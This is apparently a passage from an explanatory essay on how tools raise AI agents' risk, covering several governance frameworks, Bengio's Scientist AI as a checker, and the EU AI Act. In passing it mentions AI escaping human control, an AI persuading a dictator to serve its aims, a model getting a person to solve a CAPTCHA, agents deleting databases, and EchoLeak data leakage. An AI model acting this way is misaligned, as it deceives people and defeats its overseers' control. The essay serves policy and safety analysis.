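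Karnofsky's claim that advisers are safer could still be true even though agents have become popular. He had also considered that people might build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He argued that anyone reckless enough to do this would probably ignore research on giving an AI good goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

### Four frameworks

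The more recent *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree. It lists four characteristics that make a system more of an agent: it can reach a goal without being told how, it pursues a measurable objective, it plans over a long period, and it affects the world directly. Tools mainly increase the last of these, the extent to which the system's actions "affect the world without mediation or intervention by a human".

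A system that runs without an operator is not necessarily an agent in this sense. Chan and colleagues give the example of factory robots, which work by themselves but affect only the product they are making. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) adopts the four characteristics and illustrates directness with hacking. Malicious code written by a chatbot does harm when a user runs it, while an agent can break into a website itself.

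In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023) work backwards from an AI system's effects to their causes. They distinguish everything a system could potentially do from its affordances. Apollo Research, the safety laboratory where they worked, defines affordances as "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world". Its *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* explains that affordances determine which capabilities the system has a chance to use in its current situation. For example, a model may be able to describe every step of a bank transfer, but it can't make one until someone connects it to a bank.

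If a developer tests a model without tools and a customer then connects some, the test results may no longer describe what the model can do. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend auditing any proposed change to a system's affordances, even if the model stays the same.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, try to grade the effect of tools. They define an agent's efficacy as its "ability to perceive and causally impact its environment" and rate it from E.0 to E.5. The rating depends on how much control the agent has and where it operates:

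| Environment | Agent only observes | Constrained control | Intermediate control | Comprehensive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated (the agent acts through people) | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo E.1, because it can only affect a game, and a Waymo driverless car E.4. They rate ChatGPT-3.5 without tools E.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools E.3, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools because the models also differ. However, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect the same model's rating to vary greatly with its tools and surroundings.

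Most of the agents that have done harm so far do not fit well in the grid. Its mediated row covers effects through people, and its physical row covers effects on tangible objects. An agent that deletes a database or sells shares by itself fits neither. The paper presents the grid as a first guide and suggests that later versions could include speed, scale and reversibility, which would help distinguish a program like Knight Capital's from a slow and easily corrected one.

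In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances. Affordances "delimit the scope of actions and the degrees of freedom available". They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control and do catastrophic harm, so removing any one would prevent most risks of this kind.

That conclusion applies to loss of control, not to every danger. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can do severe harm with an AI system that has little autonomy. For example, a terrorist who gets good advice from a tool AI can choose the goal and carry out the attack without the AI's further involvement.

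### An AI without goals

The proposal from Bengio and colleagues, which they call Scientist AI, is close to Karnofsky's tool AI but goes into more detail about how to build one. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data and gives each a weight. A theory gets more weight if it predicts the data well and if it is simple. Another part answers questions by averaging over the theories:

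probability of an answer = sum over all theories of (weight of the theory) × (probability of the answer if the theory is true)

The system reports this probability and does nothing else. Its designers would train it to give the one correct probability for each question, so it could not choose an answer to influence the reader. In practice, a trained network would only approximate that probability, and the designers would have to control the errors.

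A Scientist AI could also check what an agent proposes to do. Suppose a customer writes "close the Miller account" and an agent proposes to delete the Millers' records. The request could mean "erase everything" or "stop billing but keep the records", and deletion is harmful only under the second reading. If the two readings are equally likely, the chance of harm is 50%, and a checker that blocks anything with more than a 1% chance of harm would stop the deletion. An ordinary model might settle on the first reading and delete the records.

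Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn their Scientist AI into an agent. A simple program could keep asking it what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, then carry out each answer, which is the step Karnofsky wanted developers to leave out. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of the Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, and think laws and treaties would be needed too. When they published the plan, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on small, specialised problems.

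### The office assistant under each framework

Suppose the firm's office assistant proposes refunds, which an employee then pays. Later the firm connects it to the payment account so that it can pay them itself. The model is the same, but each framework registers a change:

| Framework | Assistant proposes refunds | Assistant pays refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Low directness of impact | High directness of impact |
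| Sharkey and colleagues | It has no chance to use its skill at making payments | It can use that skill |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | E.2 | Probably E.3, though the categories fit poorly |
| Bengio and colleagues | Few affordances | More affordances, with the same intelligence and goal-directedness |

The frameworks assess the risk differently if the firm then makes an employee approve each payment. Directness of impact falls again, because the assistant can no longer move money on its own. But the account is still connected, so someone auditing the assistant's affordances would presumably ask what happens if the approval step fails. That question is more useful than directness of impact when the employee has stopped reading the requests.

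Hardly any language model would qualify for E.0, the rating for pure observation. Even an assistant whose tools only read customer records writes answers that people act on. EchoLeak showed that an answer can also carry private data out of a company when an employee's software displays it.

None of the frameworks estimates how much harm the assistant could do. The E ratings are ranks, so E.4 doesn't mean twice the harm of E.2. Every row of the table would change in the same way whether the firm connected the assistant to an account holding $500 or $5 million. The frameworks help a firm notice that it should reassess the risk when it adds a tool, but the firm still has to estimate the possible loss itself.

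### Tools in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for the systems that developers build from them, but it has no special category for agents. According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so both sets of rules can apply.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models pose what it calls systemic risk, including assessing and managing that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The amount of computation used in training is a rough measure of what a model can do, but it doesn't account for tools, since connecting a finished model to a payment account leaves that amount unchanged.

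The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Act's explanatory Recital 111 lists factors the Commission should weigh, such as the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". The formal criteria in Annex XIII cover autonomy and tools in point (e). The AI Act Service Desk says these factors can be decisive.

The Commission's guidance on agents, from April 2026, gives no example of a model designated because of its tools, and describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary. The most capable models probably exceed the computing threshold already, so the power to designate models matters most for smaller ones. Smaller models can be dangerous with the right tools, as Claude Haiku 3.5 was in the Carnegie Mellon tests.

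Applying the criterion could be awkward, because a model by itself has no tools. The same model may answer questions in one product and control a command line in another. The Commission could count only the tools in the developer's own products, which would miss any tools that customers add. It could also count every tool a customer might connect, but then almost any model would qualify.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, gives developers more detail. It lists capabilities, propensities and affordances separately as sources of systemic risk, so a developer who follows it has to consider how people will use a model as well as how it performs alone. The affordances include access to tools, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems, all of which mattered in the Hugging Face breach.

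The Code applies to companies that develop models. Firms that connect agents to their own databases fall under the rules for systems, which depend mainly on what a system is for. A system is high-risk if it is meant for certain sensitive areas, such as employment or law enforcement, or if it forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A coding agent that can delete a car-rental company's bookings would probably not be high-risk, however powerful its tools. The AI Act Service Desk cites an estimate, made while the Commission was preparing the law, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements at all.

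Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the deadlines for complying with the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and from August 2027 to August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Commission mentioned no changes to the criteria for designating models in its summary of the amendments it had proposed, but it did propose that its AI Office oversee systems built on general-purpose models. This could help with agents, because a single regulator would see both the model and its tools.

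### Tools attached after release

A developer can't test a model with every combination of tools that customers might connect. Even 20 optional tools allow 2^20 combinations, or about a million. Spera's proof implies that any subset of a safe set of tools is also safe, so if all 20 tools were safe together, the developer wouldn't need to test the smaller combinations. But the full set may well be unsafe, and customers can also write new tools that the developer hasn't tested.

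Auditing each change, as Sharkey and colleagues recommend, would work when a company adds a browser to its own chatbot. The AI Act similarly may require a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. Neither measure would stop someone who downloads an open-weight model and connects it to hacking software at home.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, proposes that the law cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. They point out that powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware, which makes any one model a poor target for regulation. They also think that rules on particular uses can burden developers indirectly by discouraging customers from using AI.

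Regulating the company would have suited the Hugging Face case, where most of the agents ran on an unreleased model and OpenAI controlled the tests, the tools and the monitoring. It would help less in the PocketOS case, where a small customer had left a powerful token on a computer, or against criminals who use open models. Someone other than the large developers would have to act in those cases, and the companies that issue tokens and host databases are well placed to do so.

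### People who act for an AI

An AI without tools can still affect the world through the people who follow its advice. Branwen makes this point about Google Maps, Karnofsky's own example. So many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic and can worsen congestion in an area. An AI may also ask people for help directly. *Aren't AIs just tools?* mentions an OpenAI model that devised a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

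Relying on people slows an AI down, and people can refuse to help or do the job badly, as many novices in the laboratory trial did even with a model's advice. So taking away an AI's tools can prevent a great deal of harm even if the AI can still talk to people.

This protection is weaker when the person has a lot of power. Bengio and colleagues worry about an AI that persuades a dictator to serve its aims in return for technological or political advantages, since the dictator can then give orders to everyone else. Trust also weakens it. Branwen expects people to check an adviser's answers less and less as they come to rely on it, until they follow its advice without thinking and are hardly different from an action tool.

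### The cost of limiting tools

By Branwen's argument, an agent with fewer tools can never achieve more than one with the full set. How much an agent loses by having fewer tools depends on its job. An assistant that answers customers' questions loses nothing if it can't delete their records. An agent loses the most when the dangerous action is the job itself, as with an assistant that pays refunds.

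Even then, the firm could give the assistant partial access. Suppose it handles 1,000 refunds a month, and 950 of them are for less than $200. It could let the assistant pay those by itself, up to $2,000 a day, and have an employee approve the other 50. The most the assistant could lose without anyone's approval would fall from the whole account to $2,000 a day, and the employee would have about two refunds to check each working day. The payment software would have to enforce both limits, because the model might not follow an instruction to stay within them.

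For a similar reason, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want safeguards to match the risk, so that rules don't burden harmless systems or leave powerful ones unchecked. Competition makes this harder to achieve voluntarily, because a firm that pays for careful checks may lose business to a rival that doesn't. A legal requirement would apply to both.

### Tools that defenders need

Treating tools as a source of risk can hinder people who protect others, because they often need the same tools as attackers. For example, chemistry software that might help a poisoner also helps people who develop medicines. Similarly, safeguards kept Hugging Face's staff from using commercial models to analyse the breach.

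Approving users individually reduces this drawback. OpenAI and Anthropic both give selected organisations more freedom with their strongest models than the public gets. But such schemes tend to favour large, well-known organisations, and a small hospital may need the help just as much.

Giving both sides the same tools doesn't necessarily remove the danger, because defence can depend on steps that AI does little to speed up. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an engineered virus. Friendly AI systems might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and manufacturing could still take months or years, during which people would keep dying.
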